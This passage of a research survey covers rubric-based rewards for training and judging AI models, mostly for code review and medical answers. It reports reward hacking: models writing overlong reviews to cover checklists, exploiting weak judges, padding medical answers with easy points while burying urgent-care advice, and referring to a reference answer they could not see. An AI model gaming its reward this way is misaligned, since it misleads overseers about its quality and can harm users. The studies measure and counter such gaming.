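*Sphinx* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models without any human review comments. The training data came from about 200,000 GitHub pull requests. After filtering, each remaining example changed a single file and had been merged, meaning the project had accepted the code. A language model wrote its own version of the code from a description of the change, compared it with the merged code, and wrote review comments about the differences. It then turned those comments into a checklist of small, specific points. This produced about 45,000 examples.

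The checklist therefore comes indirectly from accepted human code, through a model's mistakes. The researchers never scored human comments against it. Doing so would have been difficult, because the original reviewers commented on code that a person submitted, while the checklist concerns a version that a model wrote later. *Sphinx* thus avoids the conflict between human comments and the rubric and provides no evidence about which would prevail.

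The benchmark has 500 examples in each of five programming languages, of which 450 contain problems and 50 do not. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 100, is

$$100\,(0.9\,B + 0.1\,F),$$

where $B$ is the average share of checklist points that a review covers when the code has problems, and $F$ is the share of problem-free examples for which the model suggests nothing. The researchers first fine-tuned models to imitate the generated reviews. They then used reinforcement learning on the smaller ones, with the checklist as the reward and o3-mini as the judge.

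| Model | Before training | After imitation | After the checklist reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 22.50 | 24.10 | 25.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 25.19 | 28.38 | 30.21 |
| GPT-4o mini | 28.84 | 37.99 | not possible |
| GPT-4o | 29.40 | 41.12 | not possible |

Imitation improved the 14-billion-parameter model at least as much as the checklist reward did, and the two had about the same effect on the smaller model. GPT-4o, which was trained only by imitation, improved the most. The examples and the rubric had the same source here, so imitating the examples also raised the rubric score. The problem with the older tools may therefore come less from imitation itself than from the examples they imitated.

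The best fine-tuned model scored 20% higher than GPT-4.1, the strongest model without this training. The paper claims scores up to 40% higher than "strong baselines like GPT-4.1", but the 40% is GPT-4o's improvement over its own earlier score.

For the seven-billion-parameter model, replacing the checklist in the reward with a judge's general opinion lowered the score from 25.73 to 25.12, a small difference for a method whose main feature is the checklist. Removing the reward's penalty for long reviews lowered the score only to 25.35, but BLEU, which measures overlap with the reference reviews, fell from 11.52 to 3.25. The model had learned to write very long reviews that mentioned enough things to cover the checklist.

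Adding a KL penalty lowered the score to 22.86, below the 24.10 that imitation alone had reached. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the base model was a poor match for the data. If the penalty held the policy close to the original model instead of the fine-tuned one, that would explain why the score was so near the original 22.50.

Like the human-written BBC summaries, the model-generated references rely on information that the trained model cannot see. The model that wrote them could see the merged code, but a model reviewing the change cannot. In one example, the checklist asks for a stricter type and for descriptions of two configuration fields, because the merged code happened to have them. A reviewer might reasonably ask for neither. The fine-tuned GPT model had learned to write as if it could see the answer. Its review of this change repeatedly refers to what "the reference version"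 does, although its prompt contained no reference version.

Twenty reviewers from software engineering rated a sample of the generated reviews and checklists from the data on accuracy, completeness and usefulness, giving an average score of 4.13 out of 5. They did not compare the trained models' reviews with those of human reviewers or other models.

CRScore++ (Naik and colleagues, 2025) turns the team's earlier metric, CRScore, into a training signal. It combines a judge with code analysis tools that can verify some of their own findings. As in CRScore, the points a review should cover come from a model's claims and from these tools. A weaker model first imitates a stronger one, then learns from the stronger model's feedback and the tools' findings. The researchers found that this improved the weaker model, including on programming languages the training didn't cover.

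The tools' findings are harder to dispute than a judge's opinion, but they cover only problems that someone has written a rule for. The checklist here does not come from the human comments either. The best indication of how well those comments would do is from the study behind the original metric, where human raters gave them only 2.13 out of 5 for relevance.

### Invented problems

A checklist can reward a review for finding real problems without penalizing it for reporting false ones. The *Sphinx* score deducts nothing for a false claim about code that also has real faults. False alarms affect only the tenth of the score given for problem-free code. A model that commented on everything could therefore in principle score 90 out of 100, while one that never commented would score 10.

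OpenAI had studied this trade-off two years earlier with CriticGPT, a model for finding errors in ChatGPT's answers. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and then ranked critiques of the altered code. Because they had inserted the bugs, they could tell at once whether a critique had found one, even if they would have struggled to find it themselves. OpenAI trained a reward model on their rankings and used its scores to improve the critic through reinforcement learning.

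The contractors also recorded whether each critique was comprehensive and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks (complaints too minor to matter). The researchers separated these questions because an overall preference may not show how critiques differ on each one. One critique might describe a serious bug correctly and add a false claim, while another makes two trivial complaints that are both true. Many programmers would find the first more useful despite its false claim.

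Some of the critiques came from people OpenAI paid to review the code, so any weaknesses in those critiques can't be explained by their being part of a longer conversation. On code with naturally occurring ChatGPT errors, contractors preferred the models' critiques to the human ones in 63% of cases. The models also caught more bugs than the paid reviewers did.

The human critiques contained fewer invented problems. A setting that favored critiques with more highlighted passages helped the model find more bugs but also produced more false claims and nitpicks. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones. The 63% figure comes from models that are now more than two years old.

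## Experiments on the grader: when the rubric is what fails

Most of the training experiments in summarization and code review took the rubric as given and measured how well a model could satisfy it. Other experiments keep the texts the same and change the rubric or the judge. If good human work loses under one grader and wins under another, at least one of the graders is wrong about it. The main experiments of this kind use academic papers, fiction and medical advice, but rubric-based rewards work the same way there.

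### Expert writing that loses to model text

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write new abstracts, introductions, related-work sections and conclusions for academic papers, each about as long as the original. The same two models served as judges, including of each other's writing. A judge read the rest of the paper and compared the two versions in both orders. A version won only if the judge chose it both times.

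Without a rubric, judges preferred the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writer and the judge. The sample was probably small, because these percentages match 33 and 44 out of 52, and the researchers had a set of 52 sections from 13 papers. With a standard rubric, the model's section scored higher every time.

The instructions for writing that rubric explain much of the result. The model writing it had to list the concrete claims, methods and results that a strong section should convey, and avoid criteria that could apply to any paper. This is sensible advice in other settings, and in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, rubrics tailored to each question worked better than one generic list.

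Here, however, the rubric writer saw only the rest of the paper, so it listed facts that appeared elsewhere. The model writing the replacement section read the same text and could restate those facts. An author who had left numerical results out of the introduction because a later section reports them lost points. If the original section made a point that appeared nowhere else in the paper, the rubric writer had no way to know about it.

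Length does not explain the models' lead. The final score was the weighted average of the criterion scores multiplied by a length penalty, which gave full credit only to sections between 88% and 115% of the original's length. In earlier trials without a length limit, models wrote sections two or three times as long as the originals, which tended to raise their scores.

### Judges' preference for model-written text

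The comparisons without a rubric are harder to interpret. The judges may have favored the kind of prose that models write, or the models' sections may have been better. Having each model judge the other's work reduces the risk that a judge favors its own wording, and reversing the order removes any advantage from being read first. Neither step controls for quality, and the researchers did not have people compare the same pairs.

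These results and a related pattern that *Blind to the Human Touch* found in summarization make a bias toward model text plausible. Measuring it properly would require human and model texts that qualified readers had already rated equally good.

*RubricBench* is a more controlled test of some features that might cause such a bias. Its 1,147 pairs of responses come from existing datasets in which one response is already marked as better. Many were chosen because the worse response was at least one and a half times as long, had better formatting or sounded more confident. On these pairs, judges that wrote no rubric did no better than guessing. GPT-4o-mini chose the better response 40.2% of the time, and several reward models scored between 44% and 50%.

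These figures overstate how often judges fail, because the benchmark deliberately collects hard cases. It also does not compare human writers with models. But it shows that length, layout and a confident tone can mislead a judge, and any of these could favor a model's text over a plainer human one.

Judges that wrote their own rubrics reached about 58% accuracy, and rubrics written by people raised this by 27 percentage points. The annotators who wrote them saw only the instruction, not the two responses, so they could not tailor the criteria to a favorite. They included requirements that the instruction left unstated, such as rest breaks in a walking tour for elderly people. Models were good at checking explicit instructions but often missed these unstated requirements.

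### Rewriting the rubric until experts win

Li and colleagues tried to correct their grader with a method called RL-XAR, short for reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics. It changes the general instructions from which a model writes each rubric. One round has four steps:

1. A model follows the current instructions to write a rubric for each section in a small training set.
2. A judge uses that rubric to score the original section and a model's version from 0 to 10. The gap is the human average minus the model average.
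3. Another model, the optimizer, reads the instructions, the average scores and a list of examples that starts with those where the original did worst. It sees the criteria's names and the judge's brief reasons, but not the sections themselves.
4. The optimizer rewrites the instructions to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". A word limit forces it to consolidate advice instead of adding more each time.

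The researchers ran seven rounds on eight papers and checked the results on five others. On those five, the gap (the originals' average score minus the model's) moved from −4.2 to a peak of +2.76. The originals' average rose from 3.4 to 5.0 out of 10, while the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. (The final two scores differ by only 2.3, so they may not come from the peak round.) About three quarters of the change came from marking the model down. With a pass mark of 6, as in Lu and colleagues' audit of review comments, the average expert section would still fail, despite outscoring the model.

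The new instructions give the most weight, 35% to 40%, to staying within the section's purpose. One minor detail that belongs elsewhere limits a section to 5 out of 10 on this criterion, and a long list of results limits it to 2. Leaving out facts central to the paper counts as good judgment if they belong in another section.

Much of this is ordinary editorial advice, but some of the rules are too strict. They forbid abstracts from describing methods or giving exact results, and reviews of related work from mentioning the authors' own method. The abstract of Gunjal and colleagues' paper describes their method and reports gains of up to 31% and 7% on two named benchmarks. A reader deciding whether to continue would want both, but the rules would penalize the abstract for including them.

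### Training against the new rubrics

Li and colleagues then used the new rubrics as a reward to train Qwen3.5-27B on sections from 561 papers. They repeated the search for a gap, this time comparing experts with the newly trained model, and trained again with both sets of rubrics. They kept a third set for testing. In the table, GPT-5.6 is the judge and each score is scaled so that the expert originals get 10.

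| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert originals | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen after one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen after two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |

The first round of training raised Qwen's score above the experts' on the first set of rubrics, which it trained on. Its score fell from 10.4 to 7.0 on the second set and did not change on the third. Qwen had learned to satisfy the corrected rubrics while getting worse in a way they did not measure. The second round fixed this and raised its score on the third set to 9.6, level with Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers rank models by their lowest score on any of the three sets, which puts Qwen first. Its lead over Claude Opus 5.5 in that ranking comes from the set it trained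 on.

The researchers themselves also compared the trained and untrained versions of Qwen, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained version by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on continuations of stories. The margins are too large to be chance, so the improvement is probably real. But the raters had designed the method, and the new rubrics targeted the fault they noticed most in the untrained model's academic writing, a tendency to summarize the whole paper in each section. Neither comparison included the expert originals, so the votes don't measure how close the trained model came to expert writing.

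For stories, the experts were winners of the Nobel and Pulitzer prizes. One round of training raised Qwen's rubric score from 2.8 to 8.2, while the best of the other models scored 6.8. Training also lengthened Qwen's average sentence from 13.4 words to 27.1, compared with 17.1 in the human originals. The rubric had replaced the human originals as the guide to quality, but the researchers then used them to guide style. They multiplied the reward by a measure of how closely 12 features of style matched the original. The average sentence fell to 19.7 words, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

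The method did much less for Wikipedia articles, where Qwen rose only from 2.7 to 4.0 and GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues partly blame the judge used in training. In separate tests, a weaker judge preferred model text to expert stories and articles even with the new rubrics. Qwen may also have lacked the necessary knowledge, since the articles were on less popular subjects and it had to write each section from little more than a title and a heading. Rewards are a poor way to teach a model facts it never knew, though they can teach it to select and arrange facts.

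### A rubric built so that experts win

When RL-XAR succeeds, the human and model texts must differ consistently, but the human text need not be better. Suppose a developer applied the method to review comments and treated "why do we need this?" as the expert example. An optimizer could find that such comments are shorter than the model's, make no unsupported claims and let the code's author choose the solution. It could then write criteria for brevity, caution and respect for the author. These would sound as reasonable as the rules for academic sections, and the bare question would score higher than the model's comments.

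On the second set of rubrics, the outcome depends heavily on which model the experts are compared with. The optimizer wrote that set to place experts above the version of Qwen trained for one round, but GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and even the untrained Qwen beat the experts on it. If a score above 10 meant writing better than an expert, the untrained Qwen would already do so.

In the academic experiment, the researchers also relied on a model to choose the experts. Muse Spark 1.1 rated 400 papers for writing quality, and the researchers kept the 13 it rated highest. In the first experiment, the same model wrote the competing sections, produced the rubrics and judged the results. The stories and Wikipedia articles are a firmer basis for the method because people had awarded the stories prizes and reviewed the articles.

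Some evidence suggests that the new rubrics measure more than human style. GPT-5.6, used as an independent judge, also scored the originals above Muse Spark's sections on the held-out papers, by 1.79 points. More important, the originals' lead over sections by GPT-5.6 grew with the quality of the human writing, from 0.37 points for low-quality papers to 0.95 for medium-quality papers and 1.39 for high-quality papers. If the rubrics measured only human style, the lead should have been about the same for all three groups.

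If Muse Spark's ratings were also used to sort the papers into the three groups, this check partly measures agreement between models. Even the low-quality papers beat GPT-5.6, so either their sections were better or the rubrics still gave some credit for human style. Readers could settle the question by comparing original and model sections blind. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, people who made this comparison for summaries of difficult documents usually preferred the human ones. That makes it reasonable to suspect that experts can beat strong models at academic writing, but the rubric scores cannot confirm it.

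The small gap for low-quality papers also limits where the method is useful. When the references are weak, an optimizer has few real strengths to find and may turn the writers' bad habits into criteria. Scraped review comments would therefore be a poor starting point, and much less safe than comments commissioned from experienced reviewers.

### Scoring higher by including more

Like the learned reward in the Reddit experiment, rubric rewards are prone to over-optimization. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished two causes. The judge may give credit for criteria that an answer does not meet, or the rubric may leave out something that matters.

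To study the judge, the researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. At regular intervals, three leading models from different companies checked the answers against the same rubrics. Of the criteria for which the training judge had just begun to give credit, the researchers calculated the weighted share that all three models rejected.

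| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. The medical model trained with it peaked at step 200 on the separate HealthBench test, then lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge was still improving on that test when training ended.

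The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They accepted part of a requirement as the whole, treated something implied as stated, or gave credit for a related point, and each type made up roughly a third of the mistakes. In code review, the first mistake might be passing a comment that proposes a fix when the criterion also requires a reason.

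Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to detect the problem without the three checkers. They put the rubric $C$ into the trained model's own prompt $x$, sampled answers $y$, and measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,C)}\left[\frac{\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi(y\mid x,C)}{|y|}\right].$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. $\Delta$ is normally negative and approaches zero as the model learns to write, without being given the rubric, what it would write with it. Within each run, $\Delta$ correlated with the checkers' scores at between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weaker judge, $\Delta$ stopped improving midway through training even though the reward continued to rise, so a developer could use $\Delta$ to decide when to stop training. It would not reveal a bad rubric, because it measures only how well the model has learned the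 rubric it was given.

A better judge did not solve the second problem. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the three checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

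The rubrics' contents may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a warning or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% went to avoiding something or to being correct.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include something | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
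| Avoid something or be correct | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

These figures imply that the first row added about 13.4 points to a reward out of 100, while the second subtracted about 0.2. Even if the trained model had failed every criterion in the second row, it would have lost only 4.4 points there, and its total reward would still have risen substantially. Training therefore put little pressure on the model to preserve accuracy or restraint. The answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues call this a correlation because they did not change the weights and retrain.

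This imbalance is hard to avoid because it is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways an answer could go wrong. HealthBench's physician-written criteria are less lopsided but still give 76.1% of their weight to content an answer should include. The checklist for academic sections had a more extreme version of the same fault, and it gave the wrong ranking before any training.

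### Adding up the points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that adding up separate criteria in the rubric reward causes much of the damage, because a model can make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones. For example, someone who writes "My baby has a fever" needs to know whether to seek urgent care. A model trained on a weighted sum replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case, one of which was not to bury the advice to see a doctor.

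The study measured two kinds of quality in the medical answers of Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer clearly tells the person to get emergency help. Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

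The researchers could see the incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how much this changed the reward on a 100-point scale.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analyzing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Remove the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

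A paraphrase that kept the meaning changed the reward by about one point. Under the weighted sum, removing the most important advice therefore lowered the reward by no more than rewording the answer changed it, and naming one extra item raised it by several times as much. A developer could test a code review rubric the same way, by deleting the explanation of a bug from a review or adding a needless warning.

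The last column comes from the proposed fix, ProRubric. A model sorts the criteria for each question into two to five groups and rewrites each group as one requirement. An answer earns the weight of a group only if it meets everything in it. Each requirement also ends with a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels all the credit for that group. Apart from the failure clauses, the reward is

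$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i\in I_k} c_i}{\sum_k W_k},$$

where $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$ and $W_k$ is their total weight.

In the cache example, the first group might require a comment to name the problem, say why it matters and propose a fix, while brevity forms its own group. A brief comment that names and explains the problem but offers no fix would score 0.75 under the ordinary sum and 0.25 with grouping, the same as the bare question. Grouping stops a model from collecting easy points, but it also removes the partial credit that helps a weak model find better outputs. When the researchers put all the criteria into one group, about two thirds of the sets of answers they compared during training had identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from those sets.

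| Medical training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with a shorter length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Asking the judge for one overall rating instead recovered slightly more. Shortening the answers by 42% had almost no effect, so length alone was not the cause. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning much.

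ProRubric still left the model well below its starting point. The group scores are summed, so a model can still gain by covering more groups. Adding a single criterion for directness, scope and suitability to the person also helped, raising appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.2 with ProRubric. The gain is less surprising because that criterion resembles the test, but it still supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view that missing criteria matter. There is also evidence that summing the scores matters.

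Imitation avoided the loss. Fine-tuning the same model on answers that had each scored best of six under a rubric raised its appropriateness to 66.3, and its coverage about matched ProRubric's. Selecting the best of six uses the rubric only to choose among existing answers, whereas reinforcement learning rewards the model for finding new ways to score. However, the fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy by 5.1 points on a set of difficult science questions.

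Language models made all these measurements, and their judgments sometimes conflict. After training on science questions with the weighted sum, one judge without a rubric chose the untrained model in 1.2% of the pairs it decided, while another chose it in 90.3%. In medicine, both chose the untrained model. In creative and practical writing, both almost always chose the trained one, and appropriateness rose by 16 points. A weighted sum can therefore work well for some tasks. Neither study tested summaries or review comments, but *Sphinx* produced very long reviews without a length penalty, which suggests that code review is vulnerable.

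### Finding the missing criteria during training

A rubric writer cannot foresee every fault, but a developer can add criteria as faults appear. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare answers from the policy in training with those from an earlier version. The language model described differences that the rubric did not cover and turned them into new criteria. Eight comparisons per prompt produced about eight criteria after the researchers removed duplicates.

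One of their examples is a chemistry question about testing for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives nine points for saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an accurate but irrelevant fact about solubility gets the same score as one that omits it. Researchers have also seen self-praise in answers during training, such as a claim that the advice given is the most relevant. It can persuade a judge, and few people would think to forbid it in advance.

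A short proof shows why missing criteria matter. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of the criteria in the rubric and others outside it, whose weights form the vector $w_I$. If $g$ is the average update under the true reward and $\hat g$ is the update under the rubric, then

$$\|g-\hat g\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\|^2}\;\sum_i |w_{I,i}|.$$

The possible error grows with the total weight of the criteria the rubric leaves out. Adding a correct criterion reduces that total. But the proof does not cover mistaken criteria, and a model writing new criteria could introduce its own preferences.

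People wrote the original rubrics in this study, which averaged 10.4 criteria for general questions and 18.0 for expert ones. Adding criteria during training still improved results by up to 8% over using the human rubrics alone, so even rubrics written by people can be incomplete.

### Rubrics written from human answers and comments

A human reference can be useful for writing the rubric even if it is not the best text to imitate. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two uses by training a seven-billion-parameter model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing it on 1,000 others.

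| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating without a reference | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Basing the rubrics on reference answers improved the score by 3.9 points, and these rubrics did slightly better than the human ones. When there was no reference, a better rubric writer could make up part of the loss. In a related test, o3-mini's rubrics led to a score of 32.4% and GPT-4o's to 34.2%. Li and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they let the rubric writer read the original academic section, which widened the experts' lead from 1.79 to 2.49 points with GPT-5.6 as judge. In their setting, showing the writer that section also made the rubric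 more likely to favor that particular text.

The low score for imitation suggests that criteria drawn from an expert answer can be more useful than its exact words. However, Gunjal and colleagues say that their reference answers came from experts or stronger models, so the comparison is not purely between ways of using human writing. The measurements also have the weaknesses that later studies found. GPT-4o-mini judged answers both in training and in the tests, and most HealthBench criteria are met by including something, so a model that learned to include more, or to exploit this judge's mistakes, would have scored well.

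Comments on drafts may be another source of criteria. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) inferred rubrics from reviewers' comments on particular passages. A language model drafted a rubric from these comments, then used it to predict what a reviewer would say about each passage. A judge scored each prediction from 0 to 10 on whether it raised the same concern as the reviewer's actual comment, in similar detail. Another step compared each failed prediction with the criteria behind it and revised those criteria. The cycle ran ten times.

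For research proposals, the rubric grew from five criteria in the first draft to nine in the final version. The added criteria covered problems such as unclear wording and literature reviews that list papers without comparing them. Across nine tasks, the average prediction score rose from 2.90 without a rubric to 4.93 with the final one. But in seven of those tasks, a model had written the comments to fit known criteria, so there was an existing rubric to recover. These seven gained an average of 2.4 points, while the two tasks with real comments, research proposals and student essays, gained 0.4 and 0.7 points. The 0.4-point gain is within the variation between runs.

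Yoshida and colleagues also had a model revise weak drafts using the inferred rubrics. After three revisions, the drafts met an average of 4.30 more of the known criteria with the rubrics and 3.41 more without them. They did not use the rubrics for reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether a model would exploit them as it does other checklists.

In code review, this approach could use many weak comments to help a model learn which code needs an explanation. A comment such as "why do we need this?" is a poor example to imitate, but it marks a line that a reviewer found hard to justify. A developer would still need separate criteria, or better examples, to teach the model how to write a useful comment about that code.

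## Field comparisons of human and automated code review

Studies of real projects can test whether comments that score well on a rubric are also useful. Researchers count how often developers act on comments, or check whether automated tools find the problems that human reviewers raised.

### How often developers act on comments

A large direct comparison favors human reviewers. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source GitHub projects between 2022 and November 2025 for *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*. Some comments contained replacement code that the code's author could apply directly. Developers adopted 56.5% of these suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI tools. The researchers counted a suggestion as adopted only if the revised code was closer to it than to the original and the project kept the revision. The gap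 was similar for suggestions about defects alone (53.7% and 16.7%), so differences in subject matter do not explain it.

The tools made 88,011 suggestions, and people made 25,673. The adoption rates imply that developers adopted about the same number from each, roughly 14,600 from tools and 14,500 from people. Developers did not adopt the remaining suggestions, about 73,000 from tools and 11,000 from people.

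Whether a suggestion is adopted depends on more than its quality. An author often needs a human reviewer's approval before merging a change, but can usually ignore a tool's comments. Some comments from human accounts may also contain AI-written text. A rejected suggestion may still have pointed to a real problem. Zhong and colleagues sampled 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of cases, but in another 24.0% the developer applied a different fix.

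Studies that cover only tools report higher rates because they count different events. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) counted how often someone marked a tool's comment as resolved, using 54,713 comments from 341 Python repositories. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to match tools' suggestions with what developers did next. It draws on more than 500,000 pull requests, but over half showed no human activity after the tool's review, and its main scores exclude these.

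| Study | What counts as acting on a comment | Human comments | Tool comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Adopting the suggested code | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Making and keeping a related change to human-written code | 47.6% | 24.5% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Marking the thread resolved | not measured | 54.8–72.9% |
| CodeReviewBench | Addressing the suggestion, where someone responded | not measured | about 60% |

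The 24.5% excludes changes made after further discussion with the tool, which would add a few points. Only the first two rows compare people with tools, so the 72.9% for GitHub Copilot isn't comparable to the 56.5% for human suggestions.

Closing a thread does not prove that anyone fixed the problem. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, points out that a later change can undo a successful fix. His measurements come from small synthetic programs, so they cannot show how often this happens in practice. Counting closed threads can also miss feedback that developers accepted. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions that were still marked unresolved and found that the developer had accepted the tool's feedback in 114 of them.

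### Turning a human concern into a test

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, ran tests on the code instead of relying on thread status. Their benchmark, c-CRAB, starts from human reviewers' comments on real pull requests. In one comment, a reviewer pointed out that a function for checking keyboard layouts would crash if it received the list `[1]`. The corresponding test calls the function with that list and passes only if the function returns "false".

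A language model wrote each test from the human comment and the code before and after the developer's fix. The researchers kept a test only if the old code failed it and the fixed code passed. They then gave the comment, but not the test, to a coding agent and asked it to revise the old code. If the agent's revision failed the test, they discarded the case.

To evaluate a review tool, the researchers had it review the same pull request and gave its comments to the same coding agent. If the revised code passed, they concluded that the tool had usefully raised the human reviewer's concern, whether or not the wording matched. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, described the keyboard bug so differently from the reviewer that its comment had a BLEU score of zero, but the agent's revised code still passed.

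The final benchmark has 234 tests from 184 pull requests. Claude Code did best, passing 32.1%, followed by Devin (24.8%), PR-Agent (23.1%) and Codex (20.1%). Together, the four tools passed 97 tests, or 41.5%. Claude Code and Devin each wrote more than seven comments per pull request, while the benchmark includes an average of 1.3 human comments.

Human reviewers score 100% in the paper because the researchers kept only the tests that the coding agent passed when guided by the human comments. The agent passed 234 of the 481 tests that remained before this last step, so human reviewers would have scored about 49% on the earlier set. Some of the failures may have come from the agent or from tests that were too narrow, but the same faults could also lower an automated tool's score.

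Most of the tests are also stricter than the keyboard example. Of the 234 tests, 192 inspect the text of the code instead of running it, so they can reject a valid alternative fix. In one case, a developer had limited entries in a list of column names to 200 characters. The human reviewer worried that three 60-character names would not fit and wrote, "Let's make it a TextField", which would remove the limit. Claude Code warned that a single long name might not fit and suggested a higher limit or a note in the documentation. The test looked for the word "TextField", so Claude Code failed.

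The reviewer's fix was more thorough, but the reviewer's reason for it was apparently wrong. In Django, the framework this project uses, such a limit applies to each entry separately, so three 60-character names would fit. Claude Code described the limit more accurately but proposed the weaker fix. c-CRAB gives credit for reaching the reviewer's solution, regardless of how good the explanation is.

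### Problems that human reviewers missed

A benchmark built from human concerns has no test for a problem that no human raised. If a change has five real bugs, and the human reviewer reports one while a tool reports the other four, the tool scores zero. Adding more pull requests would not help, because the tool would still get no credit for problems the reviewer missed.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents now review at least as well as people. It also argues that human reviewers often miss deep logical bugs and tend to approve AI-written code because it looks right. If so, many of the most serious bugs would never enter c-CRAB, and its results can show that tools overlook many concerns that human reviewers raise without showing that people find more bugs.

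Zhang, Ruan and colleagues examined 92 of the tools' comments on six pull requests to see what the tools were raising instead. Two annotators judged 77 of the comments (84%) useful, meaning that each identified a valid issue or suggested an improvement. The tools commented more often than people did on unusual inputs and missing tests, and less often on design, documentation and maintainability. Six pull requests are too few for a reliable estimate, and the annotators did not grade human comments the same way.

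CodeReviewBench offers further evidence that human reviewers' lists of concerns are incomplete. Besides its data on developer behavior, it has a smaller test set of 50 pull requests in which experts identified 136 issues. The researchers found 41 further concerns that at least three independent families of tools raised but the experts did not list. Agreement among tools does not prove that a concern is valid, since different models can make the same mistake. The experts also identified six issues that none of 20 tools found.

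In the same study, software experts graded 150 comments by 11 tools. They saw each comment and the complete code change, but not how the developer had responded. They rated 71.3% of the comments at least 3 out of 5 for overall quality, the researchers' threshold for a useful comment. By the researchers' count, 60.7% of the comments identified a real issue at the time of the review.

The experts rated only 36 of the 150 comments fully accurate and 80 partly accurate. For 55 of those 80, they explained that a later commit had already fixed the issue, so the researchers counted these comments as correct at the time the tool made them, which brought the total to 60.7%. This adjustment is reasonable, but it relies on how the experts explained their ratings. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 68%.

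The experts did not grade human comments or look for issues the tools had missed, so the study cannot show whether human reviewers would have been right more than 60.7% of the time. Most of its authors work for Martian, the company that maintains the benchmark, and two others work for companies whose tools it ranks.

Users' own ratings are similar. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers at Meta found the company's review tool helpful about 60% of the time. This figure also covers only the tool, not human reviewers.

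### Reviews of instructions for AI agents

The widest reported gap between human and automated reviewers is on instruction files, which are text files such as AGENTS.md that give AI coding agents the commands to run and conventions to follow in a project. A mistake in one can affect everything an agent does in that project, but no compiler or test suite can check whether an instruction is true or necessary.

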